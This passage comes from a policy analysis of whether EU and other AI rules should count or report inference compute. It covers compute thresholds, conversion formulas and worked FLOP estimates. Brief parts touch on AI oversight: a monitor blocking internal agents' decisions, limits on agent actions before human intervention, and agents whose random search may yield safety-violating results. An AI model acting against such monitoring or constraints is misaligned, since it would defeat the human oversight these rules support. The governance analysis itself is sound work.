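The final Code kept the item, dropped the word "costs" and added a footnote citing point (e) of Annex XI, on energy, as the legal basis. Under the footnote's interpretation, "energy consumption of the model" includes energy used during inference as well as training. But inference energy "depends on more than just the model itself", so the form requires only the computation, which the drafters treat as a property of the model. This choice makes technical sense because energy per token depends heavily on how many users share the chips, while the arithmetic per token stays about the same. The developer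 of an open-weight model can't know how efficiently other people will run it.

Microsoft's argument is right about point (d), which is expressly limited to training, but it does not address point (e). The Act's wording gives the drafters some support on point (e). When the legislators meant only the energy used in training, they said so, as in Annex XIII, which lists "estimated energy consumption for the training" among the ways to indicate a model's training compute. Annex XI does not limit energy consumption in this way. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also describes the duty in general terms. It mentions the requirement to document a model's energy consumption after a passage on the electricity that AI needs for both training and daily use. This is only weak evidence, since the regulator was not addressing the dispute.

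Microsoft could have made a better objection. Under point (e), compute is a substitute for an energy figure that the developer doesn't have, but the form requires inference compute from every signatory, including one that has measured its energy use precisely. A company could accept that the Act covers inference energy and still argue that it owes regulators a figure in megawatt-hours rather than FLOP. The drafters would presumably answer that providing a benchmark figure is less work than accounting for energy use across every data centre that runs the model. This is a sensible compromise, but it comes from the Code, and only a court could settle whether the Act requires it.

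Microsoft had mixed success with its other requests about the form. The final version no longer requires developers of models with systemic risk to describe where their architecture departs from standard designs. It still requires a description of the methods and models used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by computers rather than people. Microsoft also asked to report the amount of training data as a range. The drafters let national authorities see only a rounded figure but kept two significant figures for the AI Office.

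Microsoft still signed the Code. Its president told Reuters in July 2025 that it probably would, and the Commission later listed it as a signatory. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with Article 53. If the drafters are right about point (e), Meta must document the known or estimated energy that its models use in inference, but it has no such duty under Microsoft's narrower reading.

### What the benchmark figure reveals

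The form covers only one of the four measures that people call inference compute, the compute used for a fixed benchmark workload. It does not show how many people use the model, how long the model reasons about a typical problem or how many attempts it makes. A developer that follows the form's example of 100,000 generated tokens will report nearly the same figure whether its customers use 500 tokens per question or 50,000. The figure therefore provides a good deal of information about the compute used per token but almost none about inference scaling, which is the main reason for current interest in inference compute.

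However, the figure can reveal a model's size more precisely than some regulators are otherwise allowed to know. A national authority told that a model uses 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP for 100,000 tokens can divide by the number of tokens, and then by two operations per parameter, to find that the model has about 70 billion parameters. The form otherwise gives that authority only a range of 50 to 100 billion. For a mixture-of-experts model, the same calculation gives the number of active parameters, which the form doesn't request. Microsoft doesn't specify in its paper which trade secret it means, but this number would be a reasonable candidate.

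The AI Office could also use the same inference figure for a purpose unrelated to energy, which is to check a developer's account of its training. It could put the active parameters and the reported amount of training data into the formula for training compute, then compare the result with the developer's figure. The two could differ if the developer had trained on the same data several times or used a lot of compute in later stages of training, so a mismatch would justify questions but would not prove an error.

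The wording leaves developers a lot of freedom in how they measure. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates the 100,000 tokens as a hundred separate answers of 1,000 tokens. Attention then adds about 1%, and the developer reports 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP. If the model writes the same number of tokens as one continuous text, attention nearly doubles the total, to 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP. Either figure, rounded to two significant figures, would be an honest answer. Article 53(5) lets the Commission adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, with common methods that make documentation comparable and verifiable. Under the form, developers should describe their own task and hardware if there is no such act.

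### Whether any law attaches an obligation to inference

Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* compares the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging non-statutory approach, and on that basis claims that no regime attaches an obligation to inference.

The claim is accurate about thresholds. Compute used to serve a finished model doesn't count toward the thresholds in the EU's rules for systemic risk, SB 53 or the American order. But *Beyond Training* also says that the reporting requirements now in force apply to training compute, and the EU form is an exception. A signatory that releases a general-purpose model in Europe has committed to record a figure for inference compute and provide it on request. This applies even to a model trained with much less than 10^25 FLOP, because the Transparency Chapter covers general-purpose models of all sizes, apart from the open-source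 exceptions.

The exception is small because signing the Code is voluntary, the legal basis is a disputed reading of a provision on energy, and reporting a high figure has no further consequences for the developer. Still, a new duty to report inference compute in Europe would expand an existing item rather than introduce the idea. Anyone proposing it would need to explain what a regulator could do with compute per task or total compute that it can't do with the benchmark figure.

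### Users and reach in Annex XIII

The AI Act also takes some account of how widely a model is used. When the Commission designates a model below the compute threshold, it can consider usage as well as performance (EY, 2025). The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, reach in the EU market and number of registered end users. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption satisfies only one criterion, and the Commission must still make an overall assessment.

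User numbers are only a rough guide to total inference compute, because they leave out how many tasks each person gives a model and how much compute each task takes. A popular chatbot ranks high by number of users, which is appropriate if the concern is that a fault could affect many people at once. A specialist model with a few dozen users ranks very low, even though each of its answers may benefit much more from inference scaling than the chatbot's do.

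Counting business users can miss even very heavy use. Suppose a customer sent the 70-billion-parameter model 60 trillion tokens a month, as many as Meta's employees use. If the model processed every token afresh, it would use 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP in the month, more than its entire training compute. Yet the customer might count as a single registered business user, and the developer's own internal deployment might add none. The criteria on autonomy and tools are more closely related to what such a model can do, but they don't give the Commission a figure for the compute it uses.

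### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that a developer keeps under Article 53 and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The final Transparency Chapter commits signatories to answering both kinds of request. The AI Office could therefore go beyond the benchmark item and ask how much inference compute a developer allowed in its safety tests, or how much a model uses on a typical task, if it could show that the information was necessary.

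A developer that ignores a formal request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may also run its own evaluation of a model and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability or order its withdrawal from the market. Signing the Code does not protect a developer from these powers, because the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

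The 2026 revision added further powers in Articles 75a to 75d. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission can now fine a company for every day that it remains in breach, up to a daily maximum of 5% of its average daily turnover. The guide says these articles apply to developers of general-purpose models. But the articles follow Article 75, which concerns AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so they may be less relevant than the older powers to a missing entry in the model's documentation.

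The Transparency Chapter does not require the AI Office to publish its requests, and the confidentiality rules cover developers' answers. The office could therefore collect inference figures from every large developer in Europe without the public learning that it had asked.

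## The case for reporting inference compute separately

A company can use inference compute to let a model work longer on customers' questions or to produce material for training the next model. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effect on regulation depends mainly on which of these uses grows. A regulator who knows only a model's training compute can't tell how much compute goes into customers' questions. If the developer added all its inference compute to the training figure, the regulator still wouldn't know which use had grown.

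### Ord's argument about deployment and training

Ord expects each new model to spread more slowly if developers spend their extra compute on running models rather than on training much larger ones. The chips that trained a model can normally run a vast number of copies of it as soon as it is ready. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study them. But training compute thresholds would become less reliable. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute.

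A developer can also use the extra inference for training. It runs a model at great length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Each version played better when it searched through thousands of possible moves, and training on the results made the next version better even without searching. After 72 hours of training, it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

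Ord says it is not at all clear that this would work for language models. If it did, a company could greatly improve its best model without outsiders knowing, because he reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only when a model reaches the market. He therefore recommends that companies disclose their systems' current capabilities and their immediate plans for improving them.

Ord softened several of these claims in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, published in October 2025. In February he had written that heavy inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds, under a heading that began "Breaking the strategy". In the revision he wrote that it could "potentially undermine" such measures, and the heading began "Complicate the strategy". He now expected inference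 scaling only to "somewhat reduce" both the value of protecting a model's parameters and the importance of open-weight models. He also dropped a rule of thumb that counted each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training.

Ord's revision adds an explicit statement that regulators need not abandon training thresholds. He reasons that heavily trained models benefit from extra inference too, and that the most capable models will probably still be those that use a lot of compute. But he strengthened his warning that more models would be good enough for someone who wants help with a few dangerous tasks, such as acquiring a chemical weapon, because that person can use a great deal of inference on each.

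The milder version of the paper makes a better argument for a reporting duty. If inference has only weakened training compute as a guide, regulators need another measure to read alongside it rather than a replacement. Both versions end by recommending that researchers track which kind of inference is growing, though neither proposes a law requiring companies to report it. In February, Ord also objected that a threshold including inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. That is a problem for a legal threshold but not for a reporting duty, which can cover use as easily as training.

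### What *The Inference Gap* would have developers report

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a more specific proposal. It identifies three gaps in current rules and suggests a reform for each.

Developers can keep training compute below the legal threshold and make up the difference with long inference, a familiar loophole that the poster calls "threshold decoupling." Caparelli Piochi's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of better training methods.

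"Evaluation staleness" occurs when a developer tests a model with one inference budget and later offers it with a larger one, so the test results describe a weaker system than the one customers have. "Reasoning opacity" is the difficulty of auditing a model's reasoning. Some companies hide the reasoning from outsiders, and even where auditors can read it, the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

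| Gap | Reform | What the developer would provide | How others would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold decoupling | Inference budget declaration | The maximum reasoning budget per call that the service allows | Signed API specifications and detailed logs |
| Evaluation staleness | Evaluations at several budgets | Results of dangerous-capability tests, including at the maximum budget | A benchmark that extends to the same maximum |
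| Reasoning opacity | Logging of reasoning | Full records of reasoning in high-risk uses, for auditors who request them | Disclosure of any hidden reasoning, and of training that makes written reasoning less faithful |

Developers would have to report only one inference figure, the maximum budget per call. This is a limit, most naturally expressed in tokens, and not the amount of compute used. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples has a limit of 20,000 tokens, or 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP. If the developer raises the limit to 200,000 tokens after release, the declared budget rises tenfold but the training compute stays the same. A regulator could then ask whether the developer had repeated its safety tests.

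The declaration is weak because it applies only to a single call. A customer who attempts a problem 100 times uses 100 times as much compute as one who attempts it once, yet both stay within the declared limit. Caparelli Piochi points out that an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task, and that tests of single calls miss behaviour that emerges over many. By that reasoning, developers should also declare a budget for each task.

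The poster also warns that the total inference compute of agents can far exceed the compute used to train their model. This can be true of all the tasks a model performs over months combined, but it is very unlikely for a single task. An agent that made 500 calls of 20,000 tokens each would use 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP with the 70-billion-parameter model, not counting its prompts. That is less than a millionth of the model's training compute.

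Caparelli Piochi limits the declaration to services whose provider controls the computers. Developers of open-weight models would describe inference in the model card, a document published with the model, but they could not hold users to any limit. The declaration would also miss small models trained on a larger model's answers, because such models perform well without long inference. Caparelli Piochi suggests adding the reforms to the EU's Code of Practice as technical annexes. The Code already has an item for inference compute, so a declared budget would fill an obvious gap.

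### Inference budgets in safety tests

Compute per task is the measure that matters for safety testing. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that developers will find it increasingly hard to discover the most a model can do, because tests with very large budgets are expensive and outsiders keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. They suggest the more modest standard of establishing what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time.

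A regulator can apply that standard only by comparing the compute used in the test with the compute available to a plausible attacker. Suppose testers allow the 70-billion-parameter model 100 attempts of 20,000 tokens at each problem, which takes 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP. An attacker with a copy of the model and $1,000 could rent an H100 chip for 500 hours at $2 an hour. If the chip ran at 5% to 40% of its peak speed, the attacker would have roughly 300 to 2,600 times the compute the testers allowed for a single problem. The extra compute might achieve nothing, since gains from inference often level off, but the regulator would know how much less compute the test allowed than an attacker could use.

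Even so, a compute figure is a poor substitute for a description of the test. One hundred separate attempts of 20,000 tokens take about as many operations as a single chain of 2 million tokens, not counting attention, but they test different abilities. The figure also doesn't show which tools the model had. Limits on tokens and attempts are enough to compare one model's tests with the service users get.

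FLOP are useful when a regulator wants to compare different models, or to compare a test with an attacker's budget. The AI Office could itself calculate the FLOP used in a test. It can already request each signatory's benchmark figure and work out the compute per token from it, so it would only need to multiply that by the number of tokens in the test. The most valuable new item to report would therefore be the test budget, in tokens and attempts.

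Developers should find it easy to report the inference budget they used. Ord notes that the Code already requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute, so they must have chosen some budget for their tests. Results at several budgets would be better still, because results at one budget can't show how performance changes with inference compute. Goemans and colleagues consider gains from inference especially promising to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between inference compute and performance.

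### The scale of use

A regulator would want to know a model's total inference compute to judge how heavily people use it, because compute reflects differences in workload that the AI Act's user counts miss. A fault in a model that does a large share of a country's programming work might matter more than a fault in a chatbot that has more users but whose users each use it less.

A total is hard to interpret on its own, though. If the 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in a day, it might be writing a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, or making 100 long attempts at each of 500,000 hard problems. The first pattern suggests a mass-market product and the second a tool for specialists, and they raise different concerns. A regulator would need to know how the compute was distributed among tasks, such as the share used for tasks above a certain size. Combined with the company's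 chip capacity, that information would also show how many tasks a new model could take on at release, which Ord expects inference scaling to reduce.

Token counts could supply much of this information. *Beyond Training* documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already meter the tokens in each request and distinguish reasoning tokens and cached text. Companies could add up these records without measuring anything new. A rising share of reasoning tokens would be fairly direct evidence that inference was growing at deployment, as in Ord's first scenario. Converting the tokens to FLOP would mainly help compare models of different sizes.

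*Beyond Training* warns that monitoring individual requests directly affects users' privacy. Aggregate figures avoid this problem because a company's monthly total contains nobody's prompts. But a total is useless for catching misuse. A task that takes 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP would be one part in 500,000 of the daily total in the example. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would reliably stand out even to a cloud company watching its own customers for unusual spikes in compute.

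### Energy

The EU's form already requests compute for a fixed benchmark workload, and the legal basis for that request is energy. This measure is useful for comparing how much arithmetic different models need for the same job, but a regulator concerned with electricity supply or carbon emissions would learn more from megawatt-hours.

The energy needed for the same arithmetic depends on how fully the operator uses the chips. A design like Kimi K2.6's, which adds operations to reduce data movement, may even combine a higher FLOP count with a lower electricity bill.

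The argument for using compute here is that energy figures for individual models are scarce. *Beyond Training* found that no provider in its survey offered energy data for individual requests, although data centres have power meters and chips can report their power draw. The paper attributes this gap to companies' product decisions and expects the EU's energy-reporting rules for data centres to create a need for the data. Until companies publish the data, a benchmark figure is a reasonable stopgap. The Code already includes one, so energy is a weak reason to require any further compute reporting.

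### Internal deployment

The case for reporting inference compute is strongest when a company uses its own model internally, because the alternatives provide little information about that use. Customer counts exclude it. A data centre's electricity bill doesn't separate the company's own agents from public chatbots or training runs, and safety tests before a public release may come months after the company has started using the model.

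Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of such use in September 2026. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Anthropic also estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Here, leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

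The number of agents is only a rough guide to how much compute they use. Suppose 30,000 agents ran on the 70-billion-parameter model and each wrote 50 tokens per second continuously. They would use 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP a day to generate their output, and in a year they would slightly exceed the compute used to train the model. If they spent nine tenths of their time waiting for programs to finish, they would use a tenth as much. Claude's size is also unknown, which adds to the uncertainty. A figure for total internal inference compute would remove this uncertainty, and Anthropic could calculate it from its own records.

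A total would also make some of Anthropic's other disclosures more useful. The company said that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for research driven by AI. Without the totals, outsiders can't tell whether the absolute amount is rising or falling. A company could halve its compute for safety and still report 6% if it also halved the rest of its research and development compute. Anthropic cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, because some safety research takes a lot of staff time but little computation.

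Regulators have few other sources of evidence. Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes that evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Anthropic plans to publish its new figures regularly, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, but it can change that plan, and its competitors can choose different measures.

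Measures other than compute could also be required. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set that includes the capital share of spending on AI research, meaning the share spent on things like computing instead of staff. This might be a better sign of automation than a company's internal inference, which could grow simply because the company had hired more engineers who all used the same tools. In that case, the capital share might hardly change. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether human oversight can keep up. Compute figures can help with the first question if companies divide them by purpose, but they are little help with the second. Anthropic's monitoring figures are more relevant there. The company's online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions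 in August, and its reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week.

More internal inference doesn't necessarily mean faster progress either. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers' use of coding agents was growing faster than that of its other teams, but it expected overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many bottlenecks. An agent may also use little compute itself while starting training experiments that use a great deal. Conversely, progress could speed up without more inference compute, since a more efficient model could do more research with the same number of operations.

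A regulator could therefore treat a sudden rise in internal inference as a reason to ask what had changed, but not as a measurement of how quickly a company's models were improving. This would still be better than waiting for a product launch. The report would need to separate inference for customers, inference for the company's own work, and inference that produces training material. The second category would include AI agents doing research, and the third would include the repeated cycle of inference and training that Ord describes.

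## The case for adding inference compute to the legal threshold

A stronger proposal than a reporting duty would use inference compute to help decide whether the heaviest rules apply to a model. In the EU, crossing the threshold brings duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The argument is that a threshold based on training compute alone ranks some models too low. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues think it prudent to include inference in any measure of performance, and they point out that preparing a model to use more inference can take very little extra training compute. A model's training compute may therefore hardly change while its results improve a great deal. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary that defends thresholds, also suggests considering reinforcement learning, or even inference,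 as well as training compute.

Simply adding inference compute to training compute doesn't work. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Making 100 attempts of 20,000 tokens each at a problem takes 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP, which would raise the training figure by less than one part in 20 million. Adding all of the model's inference has the opposite problem. At a trillion tokens a day, a year of use takes 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the training compute, and most of that might be short, routine answers. Two of the three published proposals deal with this by counting orders of magnitude instead of operations, while the third accepts the total.

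### Converting inference into training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a rule for converting inference compute into training compute. The baseline is the inference compute that would be normal for a model with a given amount of training. The regulator calculates how many orders of magnitude the model's actual inference compute per request is above that baseline, and converts the excess into orders of magnitude of training compute. The regulator then raises the model's training compute figure by that many orders of magnitude and compares the result with the threshold.

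Under the rule, increasing inference compute by two to three orders of magnitude counts as increasing training compute by about two for most abilities, and further inference usually adds little. For mathematics and coding, an increase of five to six orders of magnitude in inference compute counts as an increase of three to four in training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. They put its baseline inference compute at about 10^11 FLOP and suppose that the developer uses 10^15 instead. They describe the excess as three orders of magnitude and treat it as equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. The model therefore counts as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. They call the example "purely illustrative" and accept that the equivalence could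 differ between tasks.

### Testing the example

Going from 10^11 to 10^15 is four orders of magnitude, not three. This is probably a mistake, since Pistillo and Villalobos correctly describe 10^14 as three orders above the same baseline elsewhere. The mistake doesn't affect the outcome, because by their account most abilities stop improving after two or three orders, so the fourth would add little, and the total of 10^26 is already well above the European threshold.

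A more serious problem is that Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as compute per request, but their baseline of 10^11 FLOP is the compute used for a single token. They derive the baseline from "compute-optimal" training, which balances a model's size against its amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have about 91 billion parameters and, at two operations per parameter, would use 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

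An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would therefore exceed the paper's baseline a thousandfold. The rule would treat this as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, even though the model has done no unusual reasoning. It would in effect lower the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP for every model that writes answers of normal length.

The exchange rate doesn't fit this baseline either. Some of the measurements behind it compare many attempts at a problem with a single attempt, so the matching baseline would be one complete answer.

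### What a repaired rule would need

A repaired rule would compare the compute used for a request with a baseline that also covers a whole request. That baseline could be the compute for an answer of standard length, based on the model's own compute per token. The paper's formula instead uses the compute per token of a compute-optimal model, though Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most models are not compute-optimal. The 70-billion-parameter model is small for its training compute, so the formula would give it a baseline of about 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, when it actually uses 1.4 × 10^11.

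Someone would then have to choose the standard length. A thousand tokens is normal for a chatbot's answer, but 10,000 might be normal for a model that reasons before it answers. The table applies both baselines to the 70-billion-parameter model. It uses the lower end of the general exchange rate, which treats three orders of magnitude of inference compute as worth two of training compute. It scales smaller increases proportionally and caps the total at two orders of magnitude of training compute.

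| What the model does | Counted compute, 1,000-token baseline | Counted compute, 10,000-token baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Makes 100 attempts of 20,000 tokens each | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

With the shorter standard answer as the baseline, 20,000 tokens of reasoning put the model far above the European threshold, but with the longer one they put it almost exactly at the threshold. Neither baseline is obviously wrong, so whether many reasoning models were regulated would depend on which one was chosen.

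The rule would also have to define a request. If a customer asks for 100 attempts in one request, the last row of the table applies. If the customer sends 100 separate requests, the row above applies to each, although the chips do the same work. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a position paper from IBM Research, Osogami (2025) points out a related problem: an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, and a different agent may retrieve them without information on how much computation they took. Measuring only the second run would leave out computation that the answer depends on.

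General-purpose models also do mathematics and coding, so the rule would have to specify which exchange rate applies. At the general rate, models trained with as little as 10^23 FLOP could reach the European threshold. At the rate for mathematics and coding, the minimum falls to between 10^21 and 10^22. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves expected regulators to find it difficult to monitor how much inference so many models used. At the end of 2024, hundreds of models were already above 10^23 FLOP and even more were above 10^22, compared with the roughly 20 they counted above 10^25.

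They also doubt that the rule would often matter, because heavy inference makes every request more expensive to serve, and developers may find it cheaper to train a better model. This is a reasonable point about mass-market products but applies less to a customer with a few valuable problems. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* expects heavy inference to be worthwhile for narrowly deployed models and for customers who will pay more for better results. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a model that uses 100,000 times the normal compute on a small fraction of its tasks. The rule would be most relevant to such uses, which a regulator would miss by looking at a model's average request.

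### Adding the logarithms

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a simpler formula, which they call "straightforward, albeit imperfect":

combined score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The logarithm of a number counts its orders of magnitude, so 10^24 becomes 24. The weights a and b set how much each tenfold increase matters. On this scale, extra inference can affect the result even though it is far smaller than the training compute.

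Ellis-Mohr and colleagues don't give values for the weights. Possible values are 1 for pre-training and 0.7 for extra inference, based on a rule of thumb that Ord later dropped. With these weights, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or 10^26.8 FLOP, close to the 10^27 in Ord's example. The conversion rule would count the same model at about 10^26 for most abilities.

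The weight of 0.7 lies within a wide range. Ord cites research in which tenfold more inference often improved performance as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of extra pre-training. The model in the example would count as 10^26 with a weight of 0.5 and 10^28 with a weight of 1. That is a hundredfold difference, whereas the European and American thresholds differ tenfold. Ord also warned that relying too much on such formulas could hide how much the benefit of inference depends on the task.

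Ord's rule also measures how much a model's inference compute has increased, while the formula from Ellis-Mohr and colleagues takes the logarithm of the inference compute itself, with no baseline. A larger model therefore scores higher for an answer of the same length. Suppose a developer spends the same 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP training a model with 700 billion parameters on only 1.5 trillion tokens of text. Generating each token would take ten times as much compute as it does with the 70-billion-parameter model. With Ord's weights, the larger model's score would be 0.7 higher, as if it had five times as much training compute. Yet it would probably perform worse, because it had so little data for its size. Dividing inference compute by a baseline for each model would solve this, but would require the same choices as the repaired conversion rule.

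The formula also sets no limit on how much inference can add to a model's score. With a weight of 0.7, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP would match the score of one trained with 10^25 if it used about 19,000 times as much inference. Ord notes that many methods stop improving beyond some amount of inference, although developers were quickly finding ways to use more before reaching that point. A legal formula would need a cap, which the Commission or a legislature would have to keep revising as methods improved.

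The formula could still be useful for research. An analyst could fit the weights to test results for one kind of task and use them to compare models. But a legal threshold needs weights that hold across tasks and models, and nobody has proposed any that they are confident would do so.

### Counting all compute

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, discusses the broadest version, which would count all the compute used to develop and deploy a model towards its classification. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to compute used for a model's training, and Caputo thinks regulators would have to stretch those words quite far to cover the compute behind reasoning models. A rule that counted every customer's use would almost certainly need new legislation.

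Caputo suggests that cloud companies could report very large amounts of inference, relative to the model's cumulative training compute, unless the user was trusted or had authorisation. Regulators could then investigate what the compute was for.

A threshold that counted total inference compute would regulate a model's popularity more than its capability. Suppose two companies run identical copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the law treats each copy separately, counting its training and all later inference towards a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Each copy starts 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold. One company runs a chatbot that processes a trillion tokens a day, so its copy crosses the threshold after 26 days. The other company's copy works on 50 hard problems a day for researchers, making 100 long attempts at each. It would take more than 700 years to cross the threshold, although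 its users get far more capability from the model on each problem.

A weak model would also cross the threshold eventually if enough people used it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If it processed a trillion tokens a day, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 19 months without becoming more capable. The log-sum formula has a milder version of this problem if a regulator uses total inference in it. With Ord's weights, multiplying a model's users by ten would raise its score as much as multiplying its training compute by five.

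Total inference compute still matters for judging how widely a fault could spread. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that someone with more inference compute could run many copies of a model in parallel, for instance to attack computer systems or personalise disinformation. But that danger depends on how much compute one malicious user controls, and the total across all users is a poor measure of it, because a million people asking for recipes can use as much compute as one attacker.

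Caputo's reporting trigger would avoid some of this confusion if it applied to each customer separately, but it would then be very hard to reach. A customer of the 70-billion-parameter model would have to process 45 trillion tokens to match the training compute. Caputo doubts the approach for a similar reason, because dangerous results might not take enough compute to stand out from safe use. He also considers such monitoring more intrusive than checks on large training runs, since regulators would have to learn something about what people were doing. He says it might become necessary if risks rose sharply.

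### Who would cross the threshold, and when

Any of these rules could make a developer's duties depend on someone else's decisions. *Beyond Training* distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it as a service and the user who sends it requests, and these are often different people. The duties for models with systemic risk fall on the developer. If a deployer raised the inference budget of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the developer could become subject to those duties without changing anything. The developer of an open-weight model might never find out that a deployer had raised the budget.

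Osogami describes a case in which several organisations run the same agent on the same problem, perhaps without knowing about one another. The agent searches partly at random, so each additional run makes it more likely that at least one run finds a solution, including one that violates a critical safety constraint. The chance of a harmful result therefore rises with the number of organisations, but no single organisation's compute figure would reveal the increase because each one's inference compute stays the same.

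Adding inference compute would also change when the threshold applies. Heim and Koessler value training compute partly because a rule based on it can apply before and during training. Inference compute depends on how the model is used after training, so a model might cross a combined threshold months after release, when someone first ran it with a large amount of inference compute. By then a thief could already have copied its parameters.

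A law could restore some certainty by applying the threshold to the maximum inference budget that a developer declares before release. The developer would then know in advance whether its model was regulated, and one unusual customer could not push it over the threshold. But the declared maximum is a setting in the service, so a developer could move the same model in or out of the regulated class by changing it, even though the parameters would be just as dangerous if stolen. This is the practical side of Ord's objection that current thresholds target dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses.

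Continual learning creates a further mismatch. In Osogami's example, an agent finds a good sequence of steps through a long search, then fine-tunes its own model to produce the whole sequence at once, so it can do the task with much less inference. A combined measure might score the agent lower after this improvement, because the fine-tuning could add less to the training part of the score than skipping the search removes from the inference part.

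### Rules that avoid measuring inference

Ord suggested an alternative that accounts for inference without measuring it. The threshold would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower level, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them further to benefit from heavy inference. Developers would know at release whether they had done this, so coverage would not depend on how customers used the model. The 70-billion-parameter model would be covered if its developers had trained it to reason at length, even if no one used that ability.

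Ord thought this version would still be more complicated than the present thresholds and have fewer clear cutoffs. A regulator would have to decide how much reasoning training was enough. The lower tier would also become the main one if most new models had such training. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with a model above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. That number would have been manageable, but the cost of reaching that level has fallen since.

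Osogami would leave compute out of this part of the law and instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person intervenes. Developers or deployers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences were safe. Regulators would raise the limit gradually as experience accumulated. A limit on actions is closer than a count of operations to measuring what an agent can do in the world, but developers would define what counts as one action. Osogami also has no solution for agents that happen to work towards the same result without communicating.

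The European Commission could also act without a new formula, by using its existing power to designate models below the threshold. If a model performed like the most advanced ones on benchmarks when given a large inference budget, the Commission could cite those results. Examining models one at a time would be slower than applying a threshold, but the Commission would not have to decide how many inference operations should count as one training operation.

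## The case against a duty to report inference compute

Some opponents of counting inference compute think training compute is still the best first filter and don't want to complicate it. Others think compute is a poor guide to danger however regulators count it. Both groups write mainly about thresholds, and only some of their arguments also apply to a duty only to report compute.

### The downstream argument

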